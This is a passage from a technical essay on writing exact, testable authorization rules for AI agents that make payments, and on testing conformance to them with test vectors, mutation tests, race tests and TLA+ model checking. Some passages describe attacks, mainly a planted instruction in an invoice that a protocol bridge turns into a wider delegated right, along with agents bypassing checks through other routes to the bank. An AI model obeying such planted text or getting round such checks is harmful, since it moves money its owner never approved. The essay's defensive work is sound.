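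EBL-Core's grants follow a rule of this kind, but it can be hard to decide when two actions are the same. Fatmi converts every request into a standard form before computing its hash. In his example, three requests to send an email get the same hash, although two list the same fields in a different order and the third has a trailing space in the message and an empty extra field. That is sensible for an email, but a trailing space could matter in a password or a file name. Two products also need to agree on whether "400" and "400.00" are the same amount. Unless the specification lists every permitted conversion, an approval from one product may not match the same payment in another.

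Counting how often an approval has been used can fail when the connection drops and the software retries a payment. Both copies may reach the check at nearly the same moment, and each may find the approval unused. Fatmi's design finalises the decision in one indivisible step, so only one copy can use the approval. In his test, 64 concurrent workers sent a million duplicates and none executed twice. As described, however, the design counts uses by the hash of the action, so payments for two genuine invoices from Alice with identical details would count as one. The action therefore also needs to include an invoice number.

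Microsoft's software keeps no memory between calls. The host sends a complete snapshot each time, and if two snapshots both show an unused approval, the software returns the same result for both payments. So the host has to ensure that each approval is used only once.

A human click is often much vaguer than an approval in this sense. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an Internet-Draft of the kind anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as a proposal, argues that a person who approves 93 percent of permission prompts is not authorising specific acts. Lo and colleagues likewise distinguish approval of one operation from a human checkpoint that only lets the program continue. For example, an owner who clicks "continue" under the words "pay Alice" has not approved an account number.

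Some checks can also rewrite an action. AARM's MODIFY decision lets an action proceed with changed parameters, and Microsoft has a similar decision. If a check changes the payment after the owner has approved it, the approval no longer covers the payment.

### Local and higher policy

A large firm may cap payments at 1,000 euros. A branch can lower the cap to 500 but should not be able to raise it to 2,000:

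actions allowed by the branch ⊆ actions allowed by the firm

Software can enforce this by letting an action through only when both policies allow it.

Joshi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that organisations want such a strict rule. In one of their examples, an organisation bans the export of regulated datasets but lets an agent export one if it presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. The more specific permission overrides the organisation-wide ban, and they mention legal subpoenas as a case where this might be necessary.

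The invariant holds if the exception is part of the higher policy. The organisation's rule then reads "no exports without a credential from the compliance authority", and a project that follows it hasn't loosened the organisation's policy. The specification must define who may write exceptions. Many policy engines resolve conflicts by the order of the rules or by a priority number, but neither shows who had the authority to set it. A branch manager who can edit the rules could give the branch's permission a higher number than the firm's ban. AARM uses priority numbers and suspends the action when conflicting rules have the same number, which doesn't solve this problem.

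### Missing evidence

If the payment server can't reach the database of approvals, it should refuse the payment. Security engineers call this failing closed:

the check allows *a* ⇒ every piece of evidence that *a* requires is present and valid

Fatmi, Microsoft, and Joshi and colleagues all adopt the rule, though Fatmi's system may also postpone the action. AARM adopts it less consistently. Its core requirements forbid a mode that skips the check when something fails, but its description of the version that runs inside the agent's program lets the operator choose such a mode and only recommends against it. AARM also requires that an action without a verifiable identity be "denied or flagged", so one vendor could refuse a payment from an unknown agent while another allowed and logged it, and both would conform.

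If a payment system fails closed, a database fault on Thursday night means that Alice doesn't get paid on time. Vendors will hear more complaints about late payments than about missing authority checks and will be tempted to relax the rule, so a specification for payments has to make failing closed a MUST.

### Records

"The system records every decision" looks like the easiest of the six. As it stands, though, it is not a safety property, because a missing record might still arrive later. A version with a definite point of failure is

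*a* takes effect at time *t* ⇒ a record of the decision to allow *a* exists at some earlier time *s*.

Refusals need a matching rule, for instance that the record must exist before the agent receives the refusal.

AARM requires a signed record of every action, including refused ones. But Errico suggests that busy systems may have to create the records separately from the decisions, and a crash between the two steps could leave a payment with no record.

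The conflict is sharper in Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT). It requires systems to capture every relevant event, but also forbids record-keeping from holding up a decision. A storage component that fails to write a record must not report the error to the program that called it. When the queue of events waiting for export is full (1,024 by default), the software must discard the oldest one. A payment can therefore go through while its record is lost. These rules sensibly keep one full disk from stopping every agent in a company, but a firm that needs proof of each payment would rather block a payment than lose its record.

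The draft's record is also weak evidence of who approved what. The approver's identity and the hash of the action's arguments are optional, and the hash that protects the record does not cover them, so somebody could replace the approver's name without invalidating that hash. Microsoft warns readers not to rely on these fields to detect tampering and plans to protect them in the next version.

### Exact rules and judgements in four specifications

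Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is easy to confuse with the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software security foundation. Both use the abbreviation ACS.

Microsoft's policy software can run at eight points: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives, before and after a call to the model, before and after a call to a tool, and before the final output. At each point it returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so the policy checks the recipient's address before the tool runs and refuses an external one, which requires no judgement once the policy and address are given.

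OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms offer hooks (points where the platform calls outside software) and how policies act through them. The launch announcement on Business Wire lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, moving from planning to execution, storing a memory, running code and invoking another agent. The policy returns allow, deny or modify. The standard also covers a common log format and an up-to-date inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*.

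A tool call is easy to recognise, so two platforms should fire that hook at the same point. The move from planning to execution is harder to recognise because some agents plan and act in the same step.

| Specification | Exact rules | Judgements and matters left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Errico's AARM | Decide before the action; no effect after a refusal; signed record with listed fields | Whether the action fits the user's intent; how confident the system must be |
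| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Eight points for checks; same inputs give the same verdict; errors lead to refusal | Findings of classifiers and language models; enforcement and tracking of history by the host |
| OWASP's Agent Control Standard | Hook for each tool call; verdict before the action | Content of the policy; where planning ends |
| Fatmi's Faramesh | Same action, policy and state give the same decision; authorisation tied to one action; failure leads to refusal or delay | Which differently worded actions count as the same; content of the policy |

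The rule "same inputs give the same verdict" doesn't guarantee that two vendors' products will agree. Fatmi writes the decision as a function of the action *A*, the policy *P* and the state of the system *S*. Two products can each be deterministic, always computing the same result from the same *A*, *P* and *S*, yet differ from each other. For them to agree, the specification must fix the function itself, or at least the meaning of the policy language and of every input value.

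Microsoft's promise of the same verdict has a further condition, which is that any outside components a policy uses must return the same findings. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* names three kinds of component: classifiers, language models and other network services. If one vendor's language model rates an email as suspicious and another's does not, both vendors would reach opposite verdicts even though they applied the policy correctly.

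### Harmless steps that add up to a breach

AARM goes further and makes judgement a requirement. Each action has to satisfy both the written policy and a check against the user's intent.

Errico's reason is that a series of permitted steps can cause harm that no single step reveals. An employee may let an agent read the customer database and email business partners. If the agent reads the customers' personal data and then emails it to a partner, a check that looks at each action separately will pass both. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* working group, which now develops the specification, also lists such threats among its reasons for the work.

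This is a strong argument for having the check keep a record of earlier steps, but the check can do that without judging anyone's intent. One of Schneider's examples was a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a certain file. AARM includes a similar policy, which blocks email to outsiders once the session has accessed personal data. Both are safety properties, because the forbidden message breaks the rule at a definite point.

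Two implementers would apply the email policy identically if they agreed on which addresses are external and which data is personal. AARM doesn't fully ensure that they agree on which data is personal. It requires a product to use only one of three methods to identify such data: labels, patterns such as the format of an identity number, or rules about particular tools. A product that uses labels may therefore identify a customer's medical note as personal when one that uses only patterns does not. If a product's methods can't classify the data, AARM sensibly requires the product to treat it as highly sensitive.

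### Does the action fit the user's intent?

A memory of earlier steps does not address all of Errico's concerns. In another of his examples, a user asks an agent to help prepare for a customer meeting. The agent looks up the account, reads the customer's emails, notices a remark about a competitor's prices, searches for the competitor and opens confidential strategy documents. Nobody attacked the agent, and each step has a plausible explanation. A rule against that sequence is unlikely to have been written in advance.

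AARM's proposed measure for such cases is semantic distance. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If *r* is the user's request and *a* is a description of the action, then

distance = 1 − cosine(embedding of *r*, embedding of *a*),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In Errico's illustration, a user asks for a sales summary for the leadership, and the agent tries to email customer data to an outside partner. The distance is 0.72.

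Two honest implementers could disagree about that email. AARM requires the intent check (a MUST) but only recommends semantic distance (a SHOULD), and it prescribes neither an embedding model nor a threshold. A vendor with a threshold of 0.7 would block the email, while one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through. A different embedding model might put the distance at 0.55.

Two vendors could disagree even with the same model and threshold, because AARM lets them choose how to combine the distances of successive actions. Suppose three actions have distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.72, and both vendors stop the agent at 0.6. One vendor uses the highest distance so far, so it stops the agent at the third action. The other uses a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest distance. Its values are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.485, so it lets the agent continue.

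The measure may also miss the fraud that the small firm's owner fears most. If someone plants a false account number in Alice's invoice, the resulting action is still "pay Alice 400 euros", with a few digits changed. Its meaning is very close to the request, so the measured distance will probably be small. An exact comparison with the account number in the owner's permission catches the fraud.

Some products won't have the user's original request. A gateway receives the agent's tool calls, but it receives the request only if the agent's software passes it on. Errico recommends passing it on, but also allows the gateway to infer intent from the pattern of actions. In that case, the gateway checks the agent's behaviour against a purpose inferred from the same behaviour. Errico asks whether classifiers can identify intent reliably, or whether some attacks will always look like legitimate work.

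Fatmi leaves intent out entirely, arguing that judging it would destroy the guarantee of identical decisions. This matters little for the invoice, because the owner has already stated the intent exactly: Alice's account, 400 euros, once, before Friday. It matters more when a user grants broad permissions and then makes a loose request, as with the customer meeting, because the check has no exact statement to use. A narrower permission is often the best remedy, though nobody would want to list every document that might help with a meeting.

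A standard could include judgement without depending on it, if a judgement could only ever make the check stricter:

actions that the product allows ⊆ actions that the exact rules allow

A language model could then block a payment it flagged as suspicious or send it to the owner, but it could not approve a payment that the exact rules prohibit. An attacker who fooled the model still could not bypass those rules.

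Under AARM, by contrast, context can turn a default refusal into permission, for example when an agent tries to delete records and the user has asked it to clean up test data. Errico allows either immediate permission or a request for human approval, depending on the system's confidence. Only the request for approval fits the restriction above, and only if the exact rules allow such a deletion with an approval and the approval names the records.

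Under this arrangement, conforming products would still differ in which additional actions they stop, and some would annoy users with needless refusals. Buyers could compare products on these differences, much as they compare spam filters, while holding every vendor to the same set of exact rules.

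## How conformance to the invariants would be tested

A laboratory can test whether a payment server follows these rules without a language model. The check at the authority boundary has to give the right verdict whatever the agent proposes, so a short script can replace the agent. The twelve boundary tests in *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, work this way. The script simulates an agent that has already accepted planted instructions to take a protected machine out of service. It sends the same harmful request in every run, so testers don't have to estimate how often such instructions would fool a real model.

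Testing the agent itself is harder because it may behave differently each time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes running each scenario several times and, for safety rules, requiring the agent to pass every time. Even so, an agent that handles a scenario correctly 99 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of passing all ten of ten trials (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). A check that computes its verdict from fixed inputs needs only one trial per case, except where timing matters.

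### What counts as a wrong output

The tester needs a definition of failure that works without looking inside the product. Input-output conformance, or ioco, provides one. Tretmans, in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, assumed an implementation that accepts every input at any time, and defined conformance by what comes out. After any sequence of events that the specification describes, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. If *i* is the implementation, *s* the specification and σ a sequence of inputs and outputs, then

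*i* conforms to *s* ⇔ for every σ in *s*, outputs of *i* after σ ⊆ outputs of *s* after σ.

Suppose σ is "the owner approves 400 euros for Alice, the agent requests the payment, the server pays, the agent requests the payment again". The specification then allows only one output, a refusal. A server that pays again fails the test, whatever its internal design.

If the specification allows several outputs, a product conforms by producing any one of them. For example, under AARM's rule that actions without a verifiable identity are "denied or flagged", a product can do either.

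The theory counts silence as an output, because a server that never answered would otherwise pass by producing no forbidden outputs. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that the purpose is to reject such trivial implementations. The definition also catches the agent that refuses to pay anybody, provided the specification lists payment as the only allowed output after a valid request. The tester has to decide how long to wait before recording silence, and *Time for Quiescence* (2025) models that wait with time-outs. A specification for payments should therefore set a deadline for the answer.

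The definition covers only sequences that appear in the specification. According to *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015), testers usually test only those. If the specification never mentions a payment with an empty payee field, a product may do anything with one and still conform. The specification's writers therefore have to prescribe a response to each forged, expired or malformed request, as they would for any other input.

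Tretmans also gave a method for generating tests from a specification and proved that the resulting suite is sound (no correct product fails it) and exhaustive (every incorrect product fails at least one test). But an exhaustive suite may be infinite, because an agent can keep sending requests forever. A laboratory therefore runs a selection of the tests, and most of the skill is in choosing which ones to run.

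### Test vectors

A test vector is a fixed input paired with the output a conforming product must give. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for identifying and finding agents, recommends that each vector state the expected result and the reason for any rejection. Its suggested vectors include a valid credential, a credential that names the wrong subject, and a message that doesn't match its own hash. Another is an outdated cache of public statistics, which must not change the result.

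A vector has one right answer only if the verdict depends on nothing outside it. EBL-Core, the specification by Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company in Chengdu, makes this a requirement. Its decision function is

Γ*ₖ*(*P*, *I*, *x*, *Ev*, *Ctx*, *t*) → (*d*, *r*, π).

In the invoice example, *K* is the firm's highest policy and *P* is a local one. *I* is the owner's permission in structured form, *x* is the exact payment, *Ev* is the evidence, *Ctx* is other relevant facts such as the account balance, and *t* is the time. The function returns a decision *d* (ALLOW or DENY), a reason code *r*, and a derivation π, which records the steps so that another program can check them. While deciding, the product may not read its own clock, look anything up on the network or call a language model. A tester can therefore check a Friday deadline on a Tuesday by supplying a different *t*.

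Each policy can require evidence, for instance that Alice's account is on an approved list. The system classifies each requirement as VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT, and it can allow the payment only if every requirement is VALID.

A payment may break several rules at once, and two products could then refuse it for different reasons. EBL-Core prevents this by fixing an order:

1. The input is malformed.
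2. The payment does not fit the owner's permission.
3. The highest policy forbids it.
4. Evidence that the highest policy demands is not valid.
5. The local policy forbids it.
6. Evidence that the local policy demands is not valid.

The product returns the first reason that applies. A payment to Bob that also exceeds the local cap gets the second reason, because Bob is not in the permission. Two conforming products must return the same decision and reason, but their derivations may differ as long as each passes verification.

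Wu and colleagues wrote a small Python program that applies EBL-Core to financial transfers, and a verifier that recomputes each decision without calling the first program, although the two share some code. They ran 34 test vectors, including malformed requests, policy breaches and each kind of faulty evidence. All 34 produced the expected decision and reason, and the verifier's results matched.

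During development, however, the two programs had differed on whether a payment with an empty target was malformed input or a payment outside the permission. EBL-Core refuses the payment in either case, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the difference. The reason still matters because the software that receives the refusal could reasonably correct a malformed message and send it again, whereas a payment outside the permission should go back to the owner. Wu and colleagues made both programs conform to the written schema, and the score of 34 out of 34 came after that repair. The earlier disagreement is arguably more useful than the score, since it shows that one team could still read a specification this detailed in two ways, and that a simple test vector was enough to reveal it.

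A test vector with a single request can't test a rule that depends on earlier requests. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a check that raises an agent's risk score as its requests accumulate. Fernandez sent 500 transfer requests, each acceptable by itself. A version without memory approved all 500, while the check approved two, then began escalating requests for review, and refused them outright after eleven actions. Both versions approve the first request, so only a longer sequence can distinguish them. Fernandez supplies 73 signed test vectors and a program that runs whole sequences of requests against the software.

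### Changing one detail of a valid case

A refusal is informative only if the tester knows what caused it. If a test payment has the wrong payee, an expired approval and the wrong currency, a product that checks only the currency will pass. Mutation testing avoids this by starting from a case the product accepts and changing one detail at a time.

The valid case in Wu and colleagues' tests resembles Alice's invoice. A company wants to send a pre-approved recipient, also called Alice, up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency. The agent settles on 7,500, with a maximum fee of 25. The highest policy allows transfers up to 10,000 and the local one up to 9,000. The evidence shows that Alice is on the approved list, the account holds enough money and the required people have approved, and the decision is ALLOW.

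Before any money can move, the system writes an Execution Release Contract, which ties the decision to fingerprints of the payment, both policies, the evidence and the other inputs. The contract alone does not authorize the transfer. If it passes verification, a separate issuer creates a single-use grant in the state ISSUED. When the software presents the grant, a step called redemption, the system checks the conditions again. It then makes the transfer and marks the grant CONSUMED in one indivisible operation. A grant can also end as EXPIRED or REVOKED, and it cannot leave any of these three states.

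A tester can change something at each stage between the decision and the transfer. If the tester changes the payee to Bob after the decision, the payment's fingerprint no longer matches. If the evidence has expired or a policy has a new version, redemption fails, even when the new policy would also have allowed the transfer. Wu and colleagues ran 15 such checks, and all gave the specified outcome. The checks included an altered contract, an attempt to obtain a grant from a DENY, and the reuse of a finished grant.

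One of these conditions may be too strict for daily use. The context at redemption must be identical to the context at the decision, and in the example it includes the account balance and the ledger's version number. As written, any other transfer from the same account between the decision and redemption would void Alice's grant, even if the account still held plenty of money. That is safe, but a busy company might find its approvals voided within seconds, and its vendor would be tempted to leave the balance out of the context.

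Testers also have to change inputs in ways that should have no effect. Wu and colleagues list wrongly rejecting equivalent inputs among the errors to measure. A payment with its fields in a different order is still the same payment, so a product that refuses it has a fault, even though the owner loses no money.

### Two requests at once

A product that refuses to redeem a grant again an hour later may still pay twice when a retry overlaps with the original request. To test for this, Wu and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem one grant, and repeated the trial 100 times. In each trial, exactly one request succeeded and the test system recorded one transfer.

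They also ran 100 races between a request to use a grant and a request to revoke it. If the payment comes first, the grant ends as CONSUMED, and if the revocation comes first, it ends as REVOKED and no money moves. In ioco's terms, the specification allows either outcome, but a transfer after a revocation would be a fault. All 100 races ended in a valid state.

A hundred clean trials are stronger evidence for some products than for others. If a faulty server paid twice in one race out of a hundred, 100 trials would miss the fault 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). In Wu and colleagues' program, all requests wait for a single lock in one computer's memory, so a clean result is expected from the design. A payment service spread over several data centres has no such lock and needs a tougher test.

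A tester can deliberately create the unlucky timing with a test bank that delays its answer until the second request has arrived. *KedgeFlow*'s suite includes a related case, in which the action succeeds, the response gets lost and the caller repeats the request.

EBL-Core has four levels of conformance, from 0 to 3, and requires vendors to publish a test suite with mutations and simultaneous requests only at level 3. At level 2, vendors can already claim conformance to its full rules on releasing authority, so a buyer who asks only whether a product conforms may have no tests to inspect.

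### Checking every order in a small model

Model checking searches every possible order of steps in a simplified system instead of relying on chance. Suppose a careless server first checks whether an approval is unused and then, in a separate step, pays and marks the approval as used. For requests A and B, that makes four steps, which can happen in six orders if the server checks each request before paying it. In two of these orders, the server finishes one request before starting the other, so it refuses the later one. In the other four, it checks both requests before paying either, and Alice receives 800 euros. A tester who sends the requests a minute apart will see only the two safe orders, but a model checker goes through all six.

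TLA+ is a language for describing such a system as a set of states and permitted steps. A program called TLC starts from the initial state, follows every permitted step and tests the invariant in each state it reaches. If the invariant fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure, called a counterexample. For the careless server, the counterexample might be "A looks, B looks, A pays, B pays".

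The number of states grows very quickly as agents are added. Fernandez checked his protocol against 11 invariants and four properties about the order of events. The model with one agent generated about 5.7 million states, including repeats. The model with two agents had nearly 4.3 billion distinct states, and checking the 11 invariants took ten and a half hours on a computer with 24 processor cores. TLC found no violations in either model.

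That result covers only the properties on Fernandez's list. His formal model describes version 2.0 of his risk formula, and he found a fault in that version in his own experiments. An agent that did a lot of harmless work in one area could raise its score in an unrelated one, and the check would then refuse a legitimate request. Apparently none of the listed properties ruled this out. A formal model also doesn't cover programming errors in the product, so somebody still has to test the software.

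### Replaying a counterexample on real software

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) connects the two kinds of test with a tool called AgentConform. It turns a protocol's documents into a model, searches the model for violations and then tries each counterexample on real software.

Zheng and Zhang first extract every sentence from a specification that affects behaviour or authority, and record its strength (MUST, SHOULD or MAY), whom it binds and where it comes from. For MCP, they extracted 37 requirements from eight documents. When sources conflict, the main text takes precedence over the schemas and diagrams, and the tool records the conflict as an ambiguity.

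They then convert the requirements into a TLA+ model with three kinds of action: what the protocol permits, accidents such as an expiring credential, and what an attacker does. The separation lets a reader see whether a failure needs an attacker or can happen in normal use. Zheng and Zhang check the model against 11 principles of their own. One is the subset rule for delegated rights. Another says that credentials must stop working when a session closes:

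session closed ⇒ credentials revoked.

TLC stops at the first violation it finds, so they run each principle separately to get a counterexample for each one that fails.

A counterexample to the credential rule might be "open a session, obtain a credential, close the session, use the credential". Software called an adapter translates such steps into real calls, covering seven actions for MCP and six for A2A. The tester then checks whether the old credential still works on the live system. If it does, the product has the same fault as the model. If it doesn't, the product may be stricter than its specification, or the adapter may have mistranslated a step.

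Zheng and Zhang applied the principles to five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Negotiation Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to programming agents. They report 33 violations in the specifications, not counting the faults they found when protocols work in combination. If they checked all 11 principles against each protocol, this would be a failure rate of 60 percent, but elsewhere they mention checking only seven for the Agent Communication Protocol. They also report 42 tests on live software, covering reference code for two protocols and some official servers.

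Some of the principles are weaker in their formal versions. The principle on records requires every operation to have a corresponding record, but its formal version requires only at least as many records as messages. A server that logged the first message twice and the second not at all would satisfy the formal version.

### Broken rules and missing rules

An invariant can fail because a product breaks a rule in the specification or because the specification has no such rule. Zheng and Zhang distinguish these cases by tagging each property before testing it.

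Some properties are backed by a MUST requirement. According to Zheng and Zhang, MCP requires servers to sanitize tool outputs by removing dangerous content, but the official code library did no sanitizing at all. The complete absence of sanitizing made this breach easy to establish, whereas partial sanitizing would have been as hard to judge as MCP's "proper" access controls.

For other properties, the specification uses SHOULD, as in its advice that servers expire and replace their tokens. A server that ignores this advice has a weakness but still conforms to the specification.

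A2A has no rule about the scope of delegation, so an agent that passes on rights it never had still conforms to the specification. Zheng and Zhang classify this as a design gap and suggest that researchers report it as a proposal for the specification rather than as non-compliance. They use another tag where a whole area is thinly specified, as with the Agent Negotiation Protocol's vague rules for ending a session.

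The distinction would matter for certification. A certifier could withhold its mark over unsanitized outputs, but a vendor could fairly object to losing it over a delegation rule that A2A doesn't contain. The distinction also affects how to read the 33 violations, which are failures to meet Zheng and Zhang's principles. They don't say how many of the violations are based on a MUST requirement, though two of the nine properties they list as examples are.

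After a test, Zheng and Zhang classify each counterexample again. The specification may be too weak, the software may violate it, or both may be at fault. The counterexample may also come from an unsupported assumption in the model or from ambiguous text. Without these last two labels, a careless reading of the documents could produce a long list of faults that no product has.

The results are preliminary. Zheng and Zhang left the detailed findings out of their preprint so that developers can fix the faults before attackers read about them. This is normal practice, but it means outsiders can't yet check the 33 violations or the 42 tests. The introduction says that live tests confirmed violations, but a later section describes the live testing as "ongoing". The findings may also be out of date. The preprint cites the November 2024 version of MCP, whereas *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using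 AI Agents* (2026) lists a revision of 28 July 2026 as the current text on authorization.

### A test suite for Alice's invoice

A test suite for the invoice needs a clock the tester can set, policies the tester can edit, and a test bank that records every transfer without moving real money. The approval allows one payment of 400 euros to Alice's account for invoice INV-17, before Friday 9 October 2026, Berlin time. It expires at 22:00:00 UTC on Thursday and is no longer valid at that second. Company policy caps a payment at 1,000 euros, and local policy sets no limit. The request arrives at noon UTC on Thursday unless the table gives another time. Each test starts afresh with an unused approval.

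The suite also needs its own list of reasons for denial, because EBL-Core's six codes cover only the first decision, and its redemption step returns just EXECUTE or DENY. If several reasons apply, the product must return the first in this order: approval unavailable, payment differs, approval expired, approval used, company policy, local policy.

| Test | What the tester changes | Expected verdict and reason | Transfers |
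|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid payment | Nothing | Allow | 1 |
| 2. Harmless rewrite | Same fields in a different order | Allow | 1 |
| 3. Changed payee | Bob's account number under Alice's name | Refuse: payment differs | 0 |
| 4. Last valid second | Request at 21:59:59 UTC | Allow | 1 |
| 5. Expired approval | Request at 22:00:00 UTC | Refuse: approval expired | 0 |
| 6. Second use | Same request again after success | Allow, then refuse: approval used | 1 |
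| 7. Lost reply | Bank pays, its reply disappears, software retries | Refuse the retry: approval used | 1 |
| 8. Two simultaneous uses | Two copies at once, in 1,000 runs | Allow one, refuse the other: approval used | 1 per run |
| 9. Stricter local policy | Local cap of 300 euros | Refuse: local policy | 0 |
| 10. Stricter company policy | Company cap of 300 euros | Refuse: company policy | 0 |
| 11. Loosened local policy | As in test 10, and local policy permits 2,000 euros | Refuse: company policy | 0 |
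| 12. Missing evidence | Approval database offline | Refuse: approval unavailable | 0 |
| 13. Two faults | Bob's account number, at 22:00:00 UTC | Refuse: payment differs | 0 |

The last column comes from the bank's records, because a product could report "refused" after sending the order. *KedgeFlow*'s tests also keep separate counts of policy approvals, grants issued, grants used and actions sent. When a test fails, these counts help locate the fault.

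Different faults produce different patterns of failure. A server that refuses everything gets seven of the 13 verdicts right, which is why the suite needs valid payments. A server that compares the payee's name but not the account number fails test 3. A server that uses midnight in Lisbon instead of Berlin allows the payment in test 5. A product that lets local permissions override company rules can pass test 10 but fail test 11.

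The careless server from the model-checking example passes test 6 and may fail test 8. If its two steps overlap badly in one run out of a hundred, the chance that the problem would occur in none of 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000.

Test 7 requires the server to refuse the retry, though reasonable designers could disagree. Refusing protects the money, but the owner may think the payment failed and pay Alice by hand. Another specification could require the server to repeat its first answer instead. A common standard needs every vendor to do the same thing, and the writers have to choose one behavior to write the test vector.

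The suite could test delegation by giving the approval to two bookkeeping agents that both try to pay. Exactly one transfer should go through. The suite could also try to reach the bank without passing the check. In *KedgeFlow*'s tests of this kind, the system rejected a caller that had a recognised certificate but lacked the right credentials, and a caller with no certificate could not connect.

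Sometimes a test produces no verdict, for instance because the tester's script crashes before it takes the approval database offline. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a portable format for evaluation results that gives such errors their own status and never counts an unknown outcome as a pass. A laboratory that left out the crashed test and reported "12 out of 12" would be hiding that nobody knows what the server does when the evidence is missing.

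## What a passed test leaves unproven

Even if a payment server passes all 13 tests, there may be other ways to move money out of the same account. The server may also pay a criminal after all the required approvals have been given. The laboratory connects the server to a script and a test bank, but the firm that buys it adds a real bank, a language model, other agents and its own staff. Any of these can cause a loss that the tests could not have revealed.

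### Another route to the account

Two firms might buy the same certified server, and the second might also let its agent download statements through a browser logged in to the bank. The server works identically in both firms, but only the first has complete mediation, because the second firm's agent can reach the bank without going through the server. A laboratory that examined only the server could not detect this difference.

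Wu and colleagues therefore separate claims about a product from claims about its deployment, meaning the installed system with its accounts, keys and connections. A product can ensure that a payment through its own interface needs a valid grant, but whether every route to a payment needs one depends on the deployment. An agent might get around a correct check through an administrator's interface, a second tool or a credential of its own. Recovery procedures are also easy to overlook. If the firm restores Tuesday's backup after a crash, an approval that the agent used on Wednesday may be recorded as unused again.

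Even specialists make mistakes when setting up tests. In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let agents reach outside systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

The best reply is to audit the configuration as well as the product. An auditor should start by asking the bank for a list of every user, key and program that can order a transfer from the account. The auditor then finds out where the firm keeps each credential and whether the agent, or any program the agent can run, can read it. Next, the auditor tries to pay one cent from the agent's computer without using the server. Finally, the auditor compares the bank's outgoing transfers with the server's list of used grants. A transfer without a grant bypassed the server, though it may just be the owner paying a bill by hand.

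*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats compiling an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic compliance task. This is a lot of work for an agent with many connections, such as the accounting agents the paper describes, which connect to banking interfaces, business software, email and document stores.

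The audit gets easier if the firm withholds credentials the agent doesn't need. This follows the security rule of least privilege, which the teaching notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* explain as running every program with the smallest set of rights it needs. In *NIST RFI Response*, Richard Mallah (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation, finds that current agents commonly hold broad credentials that last indefinitely, so anyone who takes over an agent also takes over every account those credentials unlock. Withholding rights also makes mistakes easier to notice, because somebody will complain when an agent fails for lack of a right it needs, but nobody complains when it has one it doesn't need.

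An audit goes out of date when an employee connects a new tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, similarly concedes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the security of controls such as running an agent without the user's credentials ultimately depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone". The bank could reduce that dependence by accepting orders from the account only when they are signed with the payment server's key. A forgotten browser session could then be used to read statements but not to pay anyone. Anyone who can change that setting at the bank can still bypass the check, but the firm can keep track of two or three such people much more easily than of every program an agent might run.

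### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

A careful firm might install two certified payment servers so that one can take over when the other fails. Each keeps its own record of used approvals. If the agent sends Alice's approval to both, neither record shows it as used, so both servers pay and Alice receives 800 euros. Both servers would pass the test with two simultaneous requests, because each refuses an approval it has already used. Wu and colleagues' argument that a grant works only once depends on a single authoritative record of the grant's state, which this firm doesn't have.

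Zheng and Zhang used AgentConform to look for failures in combinations of agent protocols. They built five models in which the parts are connected by a bridge (a program that passes material from one system to another). Three models join different protocols, one chains tool servers together, and one connects separate groups of agents that delegate tasks to each other. They checked 21 invariants across the five models, and 20 failed. The other, isolation between the groups of agents, held because of the way they had built the model.

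Their most prominent example connects MCP, for tools, with A2A, for delegated tasks. Zheng and Zhang have published only the general pattern, but with Alice's invoice it could run like this:

1. The owner's agent has the right to pay Alice 400 euros. It uses MCP to request her invoice from a document server.
2. Someone has planted a sentence in the invoice that says the bookkeeping agent may pay any supplier up to 5,000 euros.
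3. The document server returns the text as it stands, and the bridge treats the planted sentence as an instruction.
4. The bridge uses A2A to give the bookkeeping agent a task with this wider right.
5. A2A gives the bookkeeping agent no means of detecting that the owner never granted the right, and it pays Bob 5,000 euros.

The firm may also struggle to reconstruct what happened, since neither protocol requires a record of what the bridge did.

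Zheng and Zhang write that nobody could detect any of the 20 failures by analysing the protocols one at a time. This is true of the whole sequence, but their analysis of the single protocols had already found the unsanitized output behind step 3 and the missing delegation rule behind step 4. By their principles, these parts were unsafe before anyone combined them. The result is therefore weaker evidence about combining safe parts than the two payment servers are. It also comes from small models, with two or three agents and two capabilities, so it gives no estimate of how often real bridges fail.

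Another of their patterns is closer to a case where each part is safe on its own. One protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive operation, and the other has no consent mechanism. The second may be adequate for harmless tasks, but a bridge that sends the sensitive operation through it bypasses the consent step.

A check at the end of the chain works well for many of these cases. If the payment server checks the payment to Bob against a permission the owner signed, it refuses at step 5, whichever protocols carried the request. The permission has to reach the server in a form the bridge can't alter. The check doesn't help with the two servers. They need a shared record, and somebody has to test them together.

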